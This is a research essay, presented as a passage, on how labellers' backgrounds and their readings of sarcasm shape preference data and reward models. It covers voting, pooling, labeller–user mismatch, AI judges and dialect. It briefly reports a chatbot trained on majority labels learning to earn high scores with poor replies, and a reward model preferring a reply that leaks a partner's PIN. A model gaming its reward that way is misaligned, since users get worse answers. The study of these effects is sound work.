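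A chatbot could avoid the problem by asking what the user meant, since a question suits either reading, but labellers may not favour such questions. In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question made a reply seven percentage points more likely to be preferred. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that an AI judge scored replies covering several interpretations of an unclear request at 8.48 out of 10 on average, and replies asking for clarification at 6.94.

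### Reward models for humour and sarcasm

Several research teams have built scoring models for humour, often from votes on jokes. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) trained a model to predict how many upvotes a joke received on r/Jokes, a Reddit forum. An upvote shows that a reader understood the joke and liked it, but a missing upvote could mean that the reader didn't understand it or didn't like it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) also used r/Jokes, but kept only jokes of at least 200 characters. This removed 87% of the 383,786 jokes, including most one-line remarks of the kind a sarcastic chatbot might make. The comments could not show why people voted as they did, because the top ones mostly continued the joke instead of explaining it.

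Other projects are closer to ordinary conversation. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) rewarded humour using a model that estimates how likely a conversation is to produce laughter. Safeguards were added to stop a chatbot from earning the reward with nonsense, but one version also rejected some witty replies. *KARMA* (2026) aligns a reward model with karma, the approval scores of an online community, and tests whether models trained with it get better at recognising humour and sentiment. Neither test covers how people from different backgrounds read sarcasm.

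Speech allows a more direct test, because the same words can be sincere or sarcastic depending on the voice. In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gave voice assistants sentences such as "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!" The assistant should thank a speaker who sounds sincere, but apologise to one who sounds sarcastic and ask what was missing. Many assistants replied in much the same way to both, and such a reply often scored 5 out of 5 for one version of a sentence and 1 for the other.

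In these cases, the reading moved the score from one end of the scale to the other. Yang and colleagues had kept only sentences for which the way of speaking affects the right reply, so their result indicates how large the effect can be, but not how often it occurs in ordinary preference data.

They also built an automatic judge that scores replies using a description of the user's voice, including whether it is sarcastic. On the sarcasm items, the judge's scores correlated at 0.78 with those of human experts when it received correct descriptions, and at 0.70 when software inferred them from the recording. Less accurate descriptions therefore produced less accurate scores, as expected from premise 2, although here a program, rather than a person, interpreted the message.

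Yang and colleagues then trained a reward model on the judge's scores and used it to train a voice assistant. The original assistant averaged 2.67 out of 5 on the sarcasm items. Training on example replies alone raised this to 4.29, and adding the reward model raised it to 4.54. A reward model can learn to score replies according to whether the user is sarcastic, and training with it can improve how an assistant responds to sarcasm.

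The experiment could not reveal differences between groups of people. The three experts who checked the judge had held a trial round to agree on how to apply the guidelines. They used the majority score for each reply and discarded replies on which all three disagreed.

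## What voting and averaging do to a difference between groups

Collecting more labels is the usual remedy for unreliable ones, and it works for mistakes that labellers make independently. One labeller clicks carelessly and another misreads a word, but in a large sample such accidents rarely change which reply comes out ahead. If n labellers choose independently, and each has a probability p of preferring the first reply, the observed share will typically miss p by

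√(p(1 − p) / n)

When p is 0.7, that is 9 percentage points with 25 labels and 0.9 points with 2,500.

A tendency that a whole group shares does not shrink in this way. In the invented example about the moved menu, group A preferred the playful reply 70% of the time and group B 40%, because fewer members of group B noticed the sarcasm. With more labels, a developer would measure both rates more precisely, but the 30-point difference would remain. Premise 3 therefore depends on what developers do with the labels.

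### Majority votes in panels of five

Suppose five members of one group judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. The playful reply wins if three, four or five of them choose it, which has the probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The last row of the table uses the rates predicted earlier for UK women over 45 and the matched younger group, based on Oprea and Magdy's false alarms.

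| Individual preference rates | Rates after a vote of five | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | 84% and 32% | 30 points | 52 points |
| 20% and 10% | 6% and 1% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 41% and 36% | 34% and 25% | 6 points | 9 points |

Voting pushes every rate away from 50%. With panels of five, a small difference between two groups' rates grows if both rates are between about 24% and 76%, and shrinks if both are below that range or both are above it. Larger panels have a stronger effect. With 25 labellers, rates of 70% and 40% become 98% and 15%.

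Voting therefore works well when a few people in each group misread an obvious complaint, such as the one about the deleted files. But it works poorly for mild remarks that divide people, and groups are most likely to differ on those remarks.

These figures assume that labellers choose independently and that every pair has the same chance of a playful choice. If the members of group A always agreed, and chose the playful reply on 70% of pairs, a vote would leave their rate at 70%. Real labels fall between these two cases. In the English part of MultiPICo, which is almost identical to EPIC, about 32% of individual labels were "ironic". Under the formula, voting would lower that to 19%. When Frenda and colleagues took the majority label for each exchange in EPIC, 649 were ironic, 2,118 were not, and 233 were ties. Excluding the ties, 23% were ironic.

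Some developers drop disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that the public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs on which labellers disagreed strongly. If two groups read a message differently, such a rule is likely to remove the pairs of replies to it, and the reward model then scores replies to such messages based on what it learned from other pairs.

### One score for a mixed pool

If each pair has only one label, the groups' choices come together when the developer fits the reward model. Suppose 80% of the labels come from group A and 20% from group B. The overall preference rate for the playful reply is

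0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

and the Bradley-Terry score gap that fits it is ln(0.64 / 0.36), or 0.58. Fitted to group A alone, the gap would be 0.85. Fitted to group B alone, it would be −0.41, so the plain reply would score higher. The pooled model has group B's order the wrong way round.

Majority labels widen the gap. If panels of five come at random from the same mixed pool, the playful reply wins 75% of the votes, and the fitted gap rises to about 1.09. The model then treats the playful reply as a clearer favourite than the labellers did. (Both figures assume many similar pairs, since a single majority label would only say which reply won.)

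Whether the wider gap matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. A system that generates several replies and picks the highest-scoring one would choose the playful reply every time with either gap, although 36% of the labellers' choices were against it. In reinforcement learning, which trains a chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, a wider gap favours the playful reply more strongly.

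An experiment in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fits this distinction. The researchers trained some Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and others on the share of labellers who preferred each reply. The majority-label models produced larger score gaps. Both kinds were about equally good at picking the best of several replies, but in reinforcement learning, the chatbot trained with majority labels soon got worse because it learned to earn high scores with poor replies. These tests used another reward model in place of human judges.

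On one benchmark, the MultiPref model trained on majority labels picked the better reply more often than the one trained on vote shares (75.9% against 71.7%). On a second benchmark, its predicted probabilities were less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.295 against 0.236. Answering 50% every time would have given an error of 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues found the same overconfidence when they compared training on majority labels with training on every individual label. On MultiPref pairs where labellers agreed, the average predicted probability for the favoured reply was 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all labels. On HelpSteer2, the averages were closer, at 0.75 and 0.72. Even the models trained on all the labels did not separate disputed pairs from agreed ones, so keeping the minority's labels in the data does not guarantee that the scores will reflect them.

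### Hidden context and the Borda count

A pooled score can behave less predictably when there are more than two possible replies. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. A standard reward model receives only the prompt and the reply, so the labeller's age, country and reading of the message are all hidden context.

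A Bradley-Terry model fitted to preference data pooled from different groups of labellers provably ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. This is the average probability that a labeller prefers a reply to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any reply any score.

Suppose that 60% of labellers read "Nice, the menu has moved again" as sarcasm and 40% read it as praise, and that there are three replies to it. The joking reply makes a joke and explains where the menu is, the plain reply only explains where it is, and the cheerful reply says how good the new layout looks.

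| Comparison | Labellers who hear sarcasm (60%) | Labellers who hear praise (40%) | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joking or plain | Joking | Plain | 60% choose joking |
| Joking or cheerful | Joking | Cheerful | 60% choose joking |
| Plain or cheerful | Plain | Plain | 100% choose plain |

The joking reply beats each of the others with 60% of the votes, so its Borda count is 0.6. The plain reply's is 0.7, the average of 40% against the joking reply and 100% against the third, so the plain reply gets the highest score. Its Bradley-Terry score is 0.3 above the joking reply's, and the model therefore predicts that 58% of labellers would choose it over the joking reply, when only 40% did. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of voting theory in machine learning, describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that wins every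 head-to-head contest.

If the developer had left out the cheerful reply, the joking one would have scored highest. So how labellers' readings affect the scores depends partly on which other replies they saw. Pooling favours the minority in this example, and would for any majority below two thirds.

A Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school pupils apply to university. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. The minority who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it, but their choices count no more than anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Similarly, a joke that mildly amuses 80% of people and insults the other 20% would win most comparisons. The researchers proved that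 no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Labels that record how strong a preference is might help, but developers commonly reduce them to a binary choice.

One test of pooling used HH-RLHF, where labellers had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, so the researchers knew which criterion lay behind each label. They then gave reward models pairs consisting of a safe reply and a harmful one obtained by tricking a chatbot. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, and one trained on the harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%. For a model trained on both, the figure was 25.1%.

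Pooling thus produced a compromise, and the difference between the labels did not disappear. But these labellers had different instructions, which probably separates them far more than age or country would. The experiment shows that a large difference can pass through a real reward model, but not whether a difference of a few percentage points would be noticeable.

### Whose labels match the majority

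In EPIC, the majority vote on irony agreed more closely with White labellers than with Asian labellers. Frenda and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa between each person's irony labels and the majority labels for the same exchanges. It averaged 0.493 for White labellers and 0.414 for Asian labellers, a significant difference (p = 0.026). Irish labellers averaged 0.500 and Indian labellers 0.413, which was not quite significant (p = 0.062). Women and men were almost equal, at 0.478 and 0.466.

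These tests rightly count each labeller once, but India and Ireland are one of ten pairs of countries, and the paper gives no test for the other nine. If Frenda and colleagues chose this pair because its gap looked large, the p-value of 0.062 is too low.

The difference between Asian and White labellers could partly be due to group size. There were 47 White labellers and 18 Asian ones, so White labellers usually had more people like themselves on a panel. Group size would not explain the gap between India and Ireland, which had 15 labellers each. Each labeller was also compared with a majority label that included their own vote. This raises everyone's kappa and probably hides some of the disagreement between a dissenting labeller and the rest of the panel.

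Researchers have found similar losses in judgements about harmful content. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes models that predict each demographic group's safety labels from simple rules. For most groups, some rules picked out content that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that averaging in reward models has the same effect. It also warns that with three labellers per post, a two-to-one split may only mean that one labeller misread the post.

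### Models trained on one group's labels

Frenda and colleagues also trained a separate irony detector for each of 11 groups in EPIC (two genders, four generations and five countries). They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the majority label within each group. All the detectors classified the same 553 exchanges. Detectors for different generations gave the same label on 71% to 87% of the exchanges, those for different countries on 88% to 97%, and those for the two genders on 85%.

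This could mean that generation matters more than country, or that the detectors agree because they have learned little. The majority label was "not ironic" for 443 of the 553 exchanges, so a detector that always gave that answer would be right 80% of the time and would always agree with another detector that did the same.

The detectors' F-scores should show whether this happened, but the EPIC paper does not say how it calculated them. If they are F-scores for irony alone, a detector that never labels anything ironic would score zero, and 0.5 would be respectable. If they are macro averages, the mean of the F-scores for "ironic" and "not ironic", the same detector would score 0.445, and 0.5 would be only slightly better.

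The scores in the EPIC paper are much more likely to be macro averages than scores for irony alone or simple accuracy. *Confidence-based Ensembling of Perspective-aware Models* (Casola, Lo and colleagues, 2023) used the same division of EPIC into training and test data and reported both the irony score and the macro average. Its BERT detector trained on everyone's majority labels scored 0.425 for irony and 0.603 as a macro average. The EPIC paper's corresponding score is 0.681, which would be implausibly high for irony alone. The evidence against accuracy comes from a follow-up study in which Frenda and colleagues rebuilt the 11 detectors and matched the original scores on each group's own labels to three decimal places. Their results add up to 620 "ironic" predictions out of 6,083, or 10%. Detectors that predict "ironic" so rarely must average at least 70% accuracy on this test, but their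 scores in the EPIC paper run from 0.466 to 0.620.

The table compares the country detectors with one that labels everything "not ironic", assuming the scores are macro averages. The last column is based on the assumption that each group's test data had the same share of irony as its labels overall.

| Detector trained on labels from | Score on the shared test (always "not ironic": 0.445) | Score on the group's own labels | Always "not ironic" on the group's own labels (derived) |
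|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.497 | 0.435 | 0.401 |
| Britain | 0.507 | 0.533 | 0.410 |
| India | 0.466 | 0.432 | 0.415 |
| Ireland | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.424 |
| United States | 0.516 | 0.461 | 0.425 |

The Indian detector was barely better than always giving the same answer, even at predicting Indian labels, and the Australian one was not much better. The two agreed on 97% of exchanges, more than any other pair, but because both performed so weakly, this is poor evidence that Indians and Australians read irony alike. Frenda and colleagues present the group detectors' higher confidence as an advantage, but the Australian detector was the most confident, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer might well be confident.

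The lower agreement between generations is hard to interpret for a different reason. The detectors for baby boomers and Generation Y disagreed on about 160 exchanges, so together they must have applied the "ironic" label at least 160 times, a quarter of the total for all 11 detectors. At least one of them therefore used the label much more often than average. The boomer detector was trained on labels from only three people, who chose "ironic" unusually often, so its output may reflect those individuals more than their generation.

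Casola, Lo and colleagues combined the answers of 11 detectors trained on demographic groups of labellers and compared the result with a combination of 11 detectors trained on random groups. With BERT, the demographic version had a macro average of 0.621 and the random version 0.573. Casola and colleagues conclude that demographic groups carry useful information. But the scores for irony itself were almost equal, at 0.439 and 0.431. Most of the advantage came from exchanges that were not ironic, because the random version labelled too many exchanges ironic. With RoBERTa, a stronger language model, the demographic version was somewhat better at irony too (0.505 against 0.475).

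The same researchers then sorted the labellers into five clusters according to how often they agreed with each other. The clusters did not correspond to gender, generation or nationality. Two clusters had five of the 15 Indian labellers each, and the other five were spread over the remaining three. Detectors trained on the clusters did about as well as those trained on demographic groups. Perhaps the important differences in how people read irony don't follow demographic groups. But pairs of EPIC labellers had only about 10 exchanges in common on average, and 82 pairs had none, so many of the agreement figures behind the clusters are little better than guesses.

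### Inconsistent labellers

All of this assumes that a label records something stable about the labeller. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often does not. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The exchange was a user saying "Hello" and the AI returning the greeting.

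Inconsistent labelling could also explain what looks like an effect of background, because random answers can make groups differ. If the women with a different first language in Oprea and Magdy's experiment had read the UK women's tweets exactly as the matched group did, but tossed a coin for 26% of their answers, they would have raised 58 false alarms, the same number as in the experiment. They would also have caught about 54 sarcastic items, compared with the actual 56. This explanation is less convincing for the US men's tweets, where it would require coin-tossing on 43% of answers.

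Random answers could also account for EPIC's results. If Asian labellers had answered at random on an additional sixth of exchanges compared with White labellers, while still using the "ironic" label as often, their kappa would fall from 0.493 to about 0.41. EPIC's data can't show whether this happened, because its software never showed anyone the same exchange twice. Its attention checks were also weak. Each labeller saw about two on average and had to get at least half of them right. Someone answering two checks at random would pass three times in four.

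However, random answers pull a preference rate towards 50% but never past it, so they can't fully explain the difference between group A's 70% and group B's 40%.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how inconsistent labellers affect majority votes in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. To measure each person's consistency, the researchers divided the variance of that person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance of randomly chosen ratings from the same person. A low ratio counted as consistent. The more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts 13 points higher on average. The researchers report that removing the less consistent labellers flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

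That percentage may be too high. According to the paper's appendix, simulated panels of five from the more consistent half of labellers reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The total of 28 is about 18.6% of 150 prompts. If the test used 150 prompts, removing the less consistent labellers reversed 11% of verdicts, and the published figure also includes reversals from removing the more consistent ones.

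The measure of consistency is also questionable, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A labeller who rates every prompt about self-harm as 95 will look more consistent than one who distinguishes a request for help from a request for a method. This could be why the "consistent" labellers were stricter. On a similar measure for sarcasm, a labeller who took all praise of software as mockery would look consistent. Asking people to judge the same message twice would be a fairer test.

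Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, ethnicity, education and income explained almost none of the inconsistency in the answers of 97 PluriHarms labellers. If the same is true of sarcasm, random answers are about equally common in every group, and would tend to make real differences in reading look smaller rather than create false ones. This gives some support for attributing differences between age groups to background rather than to random answers. It is weak evidence about first language and country, because *PluriHarms* used only English prompts and US-based labellers. Labellers working in a second language could easily be less consistent than first-language speakers, and nobody has yet measured this for sarcasm by giving both groups the same messages twice.

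## When labellers do not resemble users

A pool made up entirely of left-handed labellers would look odd, but it would do no harm if left-handed and right-handed people read sarcasm alike. Mismatch matters only on traits that affect the judgement. With two groups, the error it causes in a preference rate is

error = (A's share of labellers − A's share of users) × (A's preference rate − B's preference rate)

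This is zero if the shares match, and also if the groups have the same preferences.

In the moved-menu example, 70% of group A and 40% of group B prefer the playful reply. If 80% of labellers are from group A and 20% are from group B, 64% of all labellers prefer it. Users may be split differently between the two groups.

| Group A's share of users | Users who prefer the playful reply | Error from the 80–20 pool |
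|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 0 points |
| 50% | 55% | 9 points |
| 20% | 46% | 18 points |

When users are split evenly between the groups, the reward model overstates the playful reply's lead but still ranks the two replies correctly. When group A makes up less than a third of users, most users prefer the plain reply, and the model ranks the two replies in the wrong order.

The mistake would be hard to see in an average score. If sarcasm decides 2% of pairs, an 18-point error on those pairs is 0.36 points across the whole dataset. Overall accuracy falls by even less, 0.16 points, because the model matches 46% of users' choices on the sarcastic pairs when it could have matched 54%. That is well within the margin of error of a 3,000-pair benchmark, which is about 1.4 points for a model that is right 80% of the time.

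The error from a mismatch between labellers and users cannot exceed the difference between the two groups. Oprea and Magdy's results for age implied that preferences differ by only five or six points. Even if every labeller came from one age group and every user from the other, the labels would reverse users' ranking of two responses only where users were almost evenly divided.

The formula also assumes that users judge messages, when they usually write them. Even if a company matched its labellers to its users on every trait, the labellers would still be strangers guessing what each user meant. In Oprea and Magdy's text-only test, the matched group mistook the fewest sincere tweets by UK women for sarcasm, but US women did best on the US men's tweets.

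### What developers disclose

For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 21 of the labellers answered a voluntary survey about themselves, and 45% were American and 30% Filipino. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT's labellers were 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Those percentages are consistent with 18 respondents, in which case 22% is four people.

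*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what AI developers disclose, reports that InstructGPT had about 40 labellers, 75% of them under 35. OpenAI chose them partly for how closely they agreed with its researchers on sensitive content and which responses were better. This screening probably made the labellers more alike than their nationalities suggest, and closer to the researchers in how they read a message.

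For its chatbot Sparrow, DeepMind recruited a very different pool of labellers from OpenAI's. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), they all lived in the UK and had English as a first language. About 48% were under 35 and 28% were 45 or older. If Oprea and Magdy's results carry over to preference labels, OpenAI's labellers would have been more prone, because of their first languages, to see sarcasm where none was intended, and DeepMind's would have been more prone to do so because of their ages.

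*Decoding Alignment* found no further information about labellers for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later work. Even with a full account of the labellers, assessing premise 4 would also require knowing who uses the product and, for sarcasm, who sends it messages like the one about the menu.

### What public datasets contain

Public preference datasets are easier to examine. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset and compared it with two older ones.

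| Dataset | Labellers | Comparisons | Average per labeller (derived) | Not in English | Samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 0% | None |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 1% | UK and US (473 people) |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 66% | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India (2,215 people) |

In HH-RLHF, one person with an unusual threshold for sarcasm could have affected well over a thousand labels.

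PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) acknowledges that people from the UK and the US are over-represented, because the researchers recruited census-based samples there. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the same people, 47% lived in the UK or the US. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), which trained reward models for individual countries on PRISM, lists seven countries with numerous preference pairs: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. None of them is in South or East Asia. PRISM is also poorly suited to studying misread sarcasm, because participants held the conversations themselves and knew what they had meant.

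Community Alignment is more promising. Its labellers chose among four replies, sometimes to a message of their own and sometimes to one that the researchers supplied. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and labellers explained 44% of their choices in writing. A researcher could search those explanations for labellers who mention sarcasm, then check whether others with the same prompt took it literally. (A review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), gives the dataset 15,000 participants. That is the size of a separate survey by the same team.)

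The survey shows why a representative pool of labellers may not be enough. Nationally representative samples in the same five countries chose between replies that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones. Zhang, Milli and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and the models' English replies covered only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four replies from one model contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first, so labellers who wanted such a reply could not have chosen one.

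To test the consequences, the researchers had an AI judge relabel PRISM according to one value at a time. Fine-tuning on the original replies, which came from 21 different models, barely moved a chatbot towards the chosen value. When the researchers asked a single model for four deliberately different replies, the fine-tuned chatbots beat the original chatbots in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Varying the replies should likewise reveal more about how labellers read sarcasm.

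### When an AI model does the labelling

Developers can avoid recruiting labellers by having an AI model produce the preferences. This is common in public data, but Lambert notes that its extent at the leading companies is unknown. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned answers from an international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic preferences representing people in 20 countries. In a blind comparison, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on this data gave responses more representative of their national values. But a person's answers about religion or family don't show whether they would hear sarcasm in "Nice, the menu has moved again."

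AI labelling can pass on a difference between human groups, because the AI judge may itself have learned from human labels. Suppose a judge learned from the 80–20 pool and so gives the playful reply a 64% chance of being preferred. If it always picks the more likely winner, all of its labels will favour the playful reply, and those labels would not show a reward model that 36% of human choices went the other way. If the judge instead picked at random according to its predicted probabilities, its labels would preserve the split, but that split would still reflect the labellers' preferences rather than the users'.

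Using several AI judges may not help much. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generated preference data automatically, AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90% of 300 samples, while human labellers agreed on nearly 80%. If the judges all miss the same dry understatement, adding another one does not correct the label. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* argues more broadly that AI feedback takes decisions away from the people who contribute data and gives them to the judge and whoever writes its instructions. One sentence in those instructions could change the threshold for sarcasm on every label.

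### ChatGPT and younger labellers

MultiPICo offers the most direct evidence of whose judgements of irony a chatbot's labels match. Casola and colleagues asked ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) to label the same exchanges as their human labellers. For each exchange, they averaged the labels from people under 42 and those from people aged 42 or over separately, then correlated ChatGPT's labels with each set of averages. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below.

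| Language | Labellers aged 42 or over | Correlation with younger labellers | Correlation with older labellers | Expected for older labellers if age made no difference (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 5 | 0.398 | 0.364 | 0.27 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.172 | 0.045 | 0.12 |
| English | 25 | 0.272 | 0.219 | 0.23 |
| French | 9 | 0.324 | 0.260 | 0.24 |
| German | 12 | 0.377 | 0.332 | 0.28 |
| Hindi | 3 | 0.252 | 0.263 | 0.17 |
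| Italian | 1 | 0.415 | 0.380 | 0.26 |
| Spanish | 19 | 0.317 | 0.190 | 0.23 |

The correlation is higher for younger labellers in seven of the eight languages compared. The comparison omits Portuguese, which had only one older labeller. Hindi is the exception, although Casola and colleagues write that the pattern holds for all languages. They note that the result is consistent with InstructGPT's labellers being young.

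There is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. An average of several people's labels contains less noise than one person's label, and noise lowers correlations. Most of MultiPICo's labellers were under 42, so the younger average usually combined more labels. If any two people's labels for the same exchange have a correlation of r, then averaging n labels multiplies the correlation with ChatGPT by

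√(n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

compared with what an unlimited number of labels would give. An r of about 0.23 would produce roughly the amount of disagreement found in EPIC. An English exchange had about 3.1 younger labels on average, and 1.9 older ones if it had any, so the formula gives 70% for the younger group and 60% for the older one. If ChatGPT matched both groups equally well, its correlation with older labellers would therefore be about 0.23, close to the actual 0.219.

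The last column shows the results of the same calculation for the other languages. The correlation with older labellers is lower than expected in Dutch, English and Spanish, and higher in the other five. These estimates are rough because they assume the same r for every language and both age groups, but they show little sign of a general preference for younger people's readings.

The results by generation are also evidence against OpenAI's labellers being the cause. In Arabic, German, Hindi and Italian, ChatGPT correlated less with Generation Z, the youngest group, than with Generation X (0.272 and 0.337 respectively in German). Noise cannot explain this, because Generation Z had more labellers than Generation X in all four languages.

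Where ChatGPT does match younger people better, pretraining could be the reason. Before any labeller compared its replies, the model had learned from a vast amount of text, and younger people may have written much of the irony in it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that the influence of pretraining can persist after preference training. They compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. When scoring responses to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love".

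Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The difference between the two families narrowed early in training but remained after 77,000 preferences. After about 100,000, Llama and Gemma were close together, but both still differed from a third family, Qwen. Two companies could therefore buy the same labels from the same people and end up with reward models that score the same responses differently. The experiment concerned values, and it is unknown whether differences in interpreting irony persist in the same way.

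Nobody appears to have published a replication of the ChatGPT result on a current model. A replication would cost little, since the MultiPICo labels are public. Comparing equal numbers of labels from younger and older labellers for each exchange would remove the problem of noise.

### Whose opinions reward models match

ChatGPT's labels come from a finished chatbot, whereas Elle tested seven reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*, using opinions instead of irony. She gave each model a survey question together with one of the possible answers, repeated this for every answer, and converted the scores into shares that add up to 1. She then compared these shares with the answers of a demographic group:

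alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance between the shares / largest possible distance)

For answers that form a scale, the distance is how far the shares would have to move along the scale to match. Suppose a model's shares for "good", "neutral" and "bad" are 50%, 30% and 20%, and a group's are 20%, 30% and 50%. Moving 30% of the total two steps, from "good" to "bad", makes them match, so the distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The largest possible distance is 2, so the alignment is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7.

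The overall level of alignment depended mostly on the model, and ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 for PRISM's participants as a whole. The order of the groups was more consistent across models for some traits than for others. On 493 questions from American opinion surveys, the average rank correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizens and non-citizens. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education.

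Models can rank the groups similarly without having learned the same people's opinions. If a model gives the possible answers similar scores, its shares will be nearly equal, and it will appear to match any group whose members are evenly divided. Several such models would rank the groups alike without having learned any particular opinion. Including a dummy model that gives every answer the same score would show how much of the similarity arises this way.

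Elle also tested stereotypes, for example by asking who had probably planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim had both fled the scene. The models differed widely. One never gave its highest score to the answer that there was not enough information, while another strongly favoured that answer.

Finally, she tried to steer at least five of the models towards particular groups with a short description of a person, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question about the person's background with its answer filled in. The effects were tiny (0.06 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is the maximum), and most models matched the target group better without the prompt. A developer probably could not have corrected a mismatch in these models by adding "the user is 70 and lives in Lagos". Newer reward models may follow such information better.

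### Dialect

Understanding a group's messages is different from matching its opinions. Research on dialect comes closer to measuring understanding, because researchers reword messages while trying to keep their meaning the same.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used software to translate the prompts and replies into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. After translation, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. When "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one model switched from preferring a refusal to preferring a reply that supplied a PIN.

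All 17 models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. That result may be partly due to the translation software. On human-written texts, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no significant difference. But those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models do not normally score.

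A later test of ten reward models found no consistent penalty for African American English. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave the models reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer after both versions. Eight models scored the two versions differently on average, but all the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. Problems about algorithms scored higher in standard English, and logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in African American English.

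A dialect penalty does no harm if it lowers the scores of all the replies to a prompt equally, because only the gaps between scores matter. Elle's result shows that dialect affects scores, and the drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found shows that dialect can also change which reply scores higher.

Neither study shows that labellers caused the effect. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in preference datasets and suggest that this partly explains the lower accuracy. But Elle also tested nine language models before any preference training, and the African American Language versions were harder for all nine to predict. Adding labellers who speak the dialect would not remove that difficulty unless the data also contained more of the dialect.

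Neither study included sarcasm, but the method would suit it. A researcher could present the same sarcastic complaint in two dialects, pair each version with one reply that takes it literally and one that recognises the sarcasm, and see whether the preferred reply changes. Speakers of each dialect would have to write the complaints, because translation software could easily make a deadpan remark obviously sarcastic or lose the sarcasm.

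## Whether using labellers' backgrounds corrects the difference

A company whose labellers do not resemble its users can recruit different people or give some of its existing labels more weight. Reweighting is cheaper because it requires only the labellers' backgrounds and an estimate of the users'. Background may matter for preferences. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) found significant demographic divides in people's preferences between AI responses and linked them to details of wording such as tentative phrasing.

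The main objection is that background can predict little about any one person even when group averages differ. In Oprea and Magdy's experiment, UK women over 45 wrongly labelled about twice as many sincere tweets sarcastic as the matched group did. But the best guess about any single label on a sincere tweet was still "not sarcastic" for both groups, so knowing a labeller's age would not change the guess. This objection is less serious for reweighting, which needs only group averages, than for methods that predict how a particular person would answer.

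### Reweighting 1,000 labels

In the moved-menu example, 70% of group A and 40% of group B prefer the playful reply. Suppose a company has 800 labels from group A and 200 from group B, but 20% of its users belong to group A and 80% to group B. Each label's weight is its group's share of users divided by its group's share of labels, which gives 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for group A and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for group B. The weighted preference rate is

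(800 × 0.25 × 0.7 + 200 × 4 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.46

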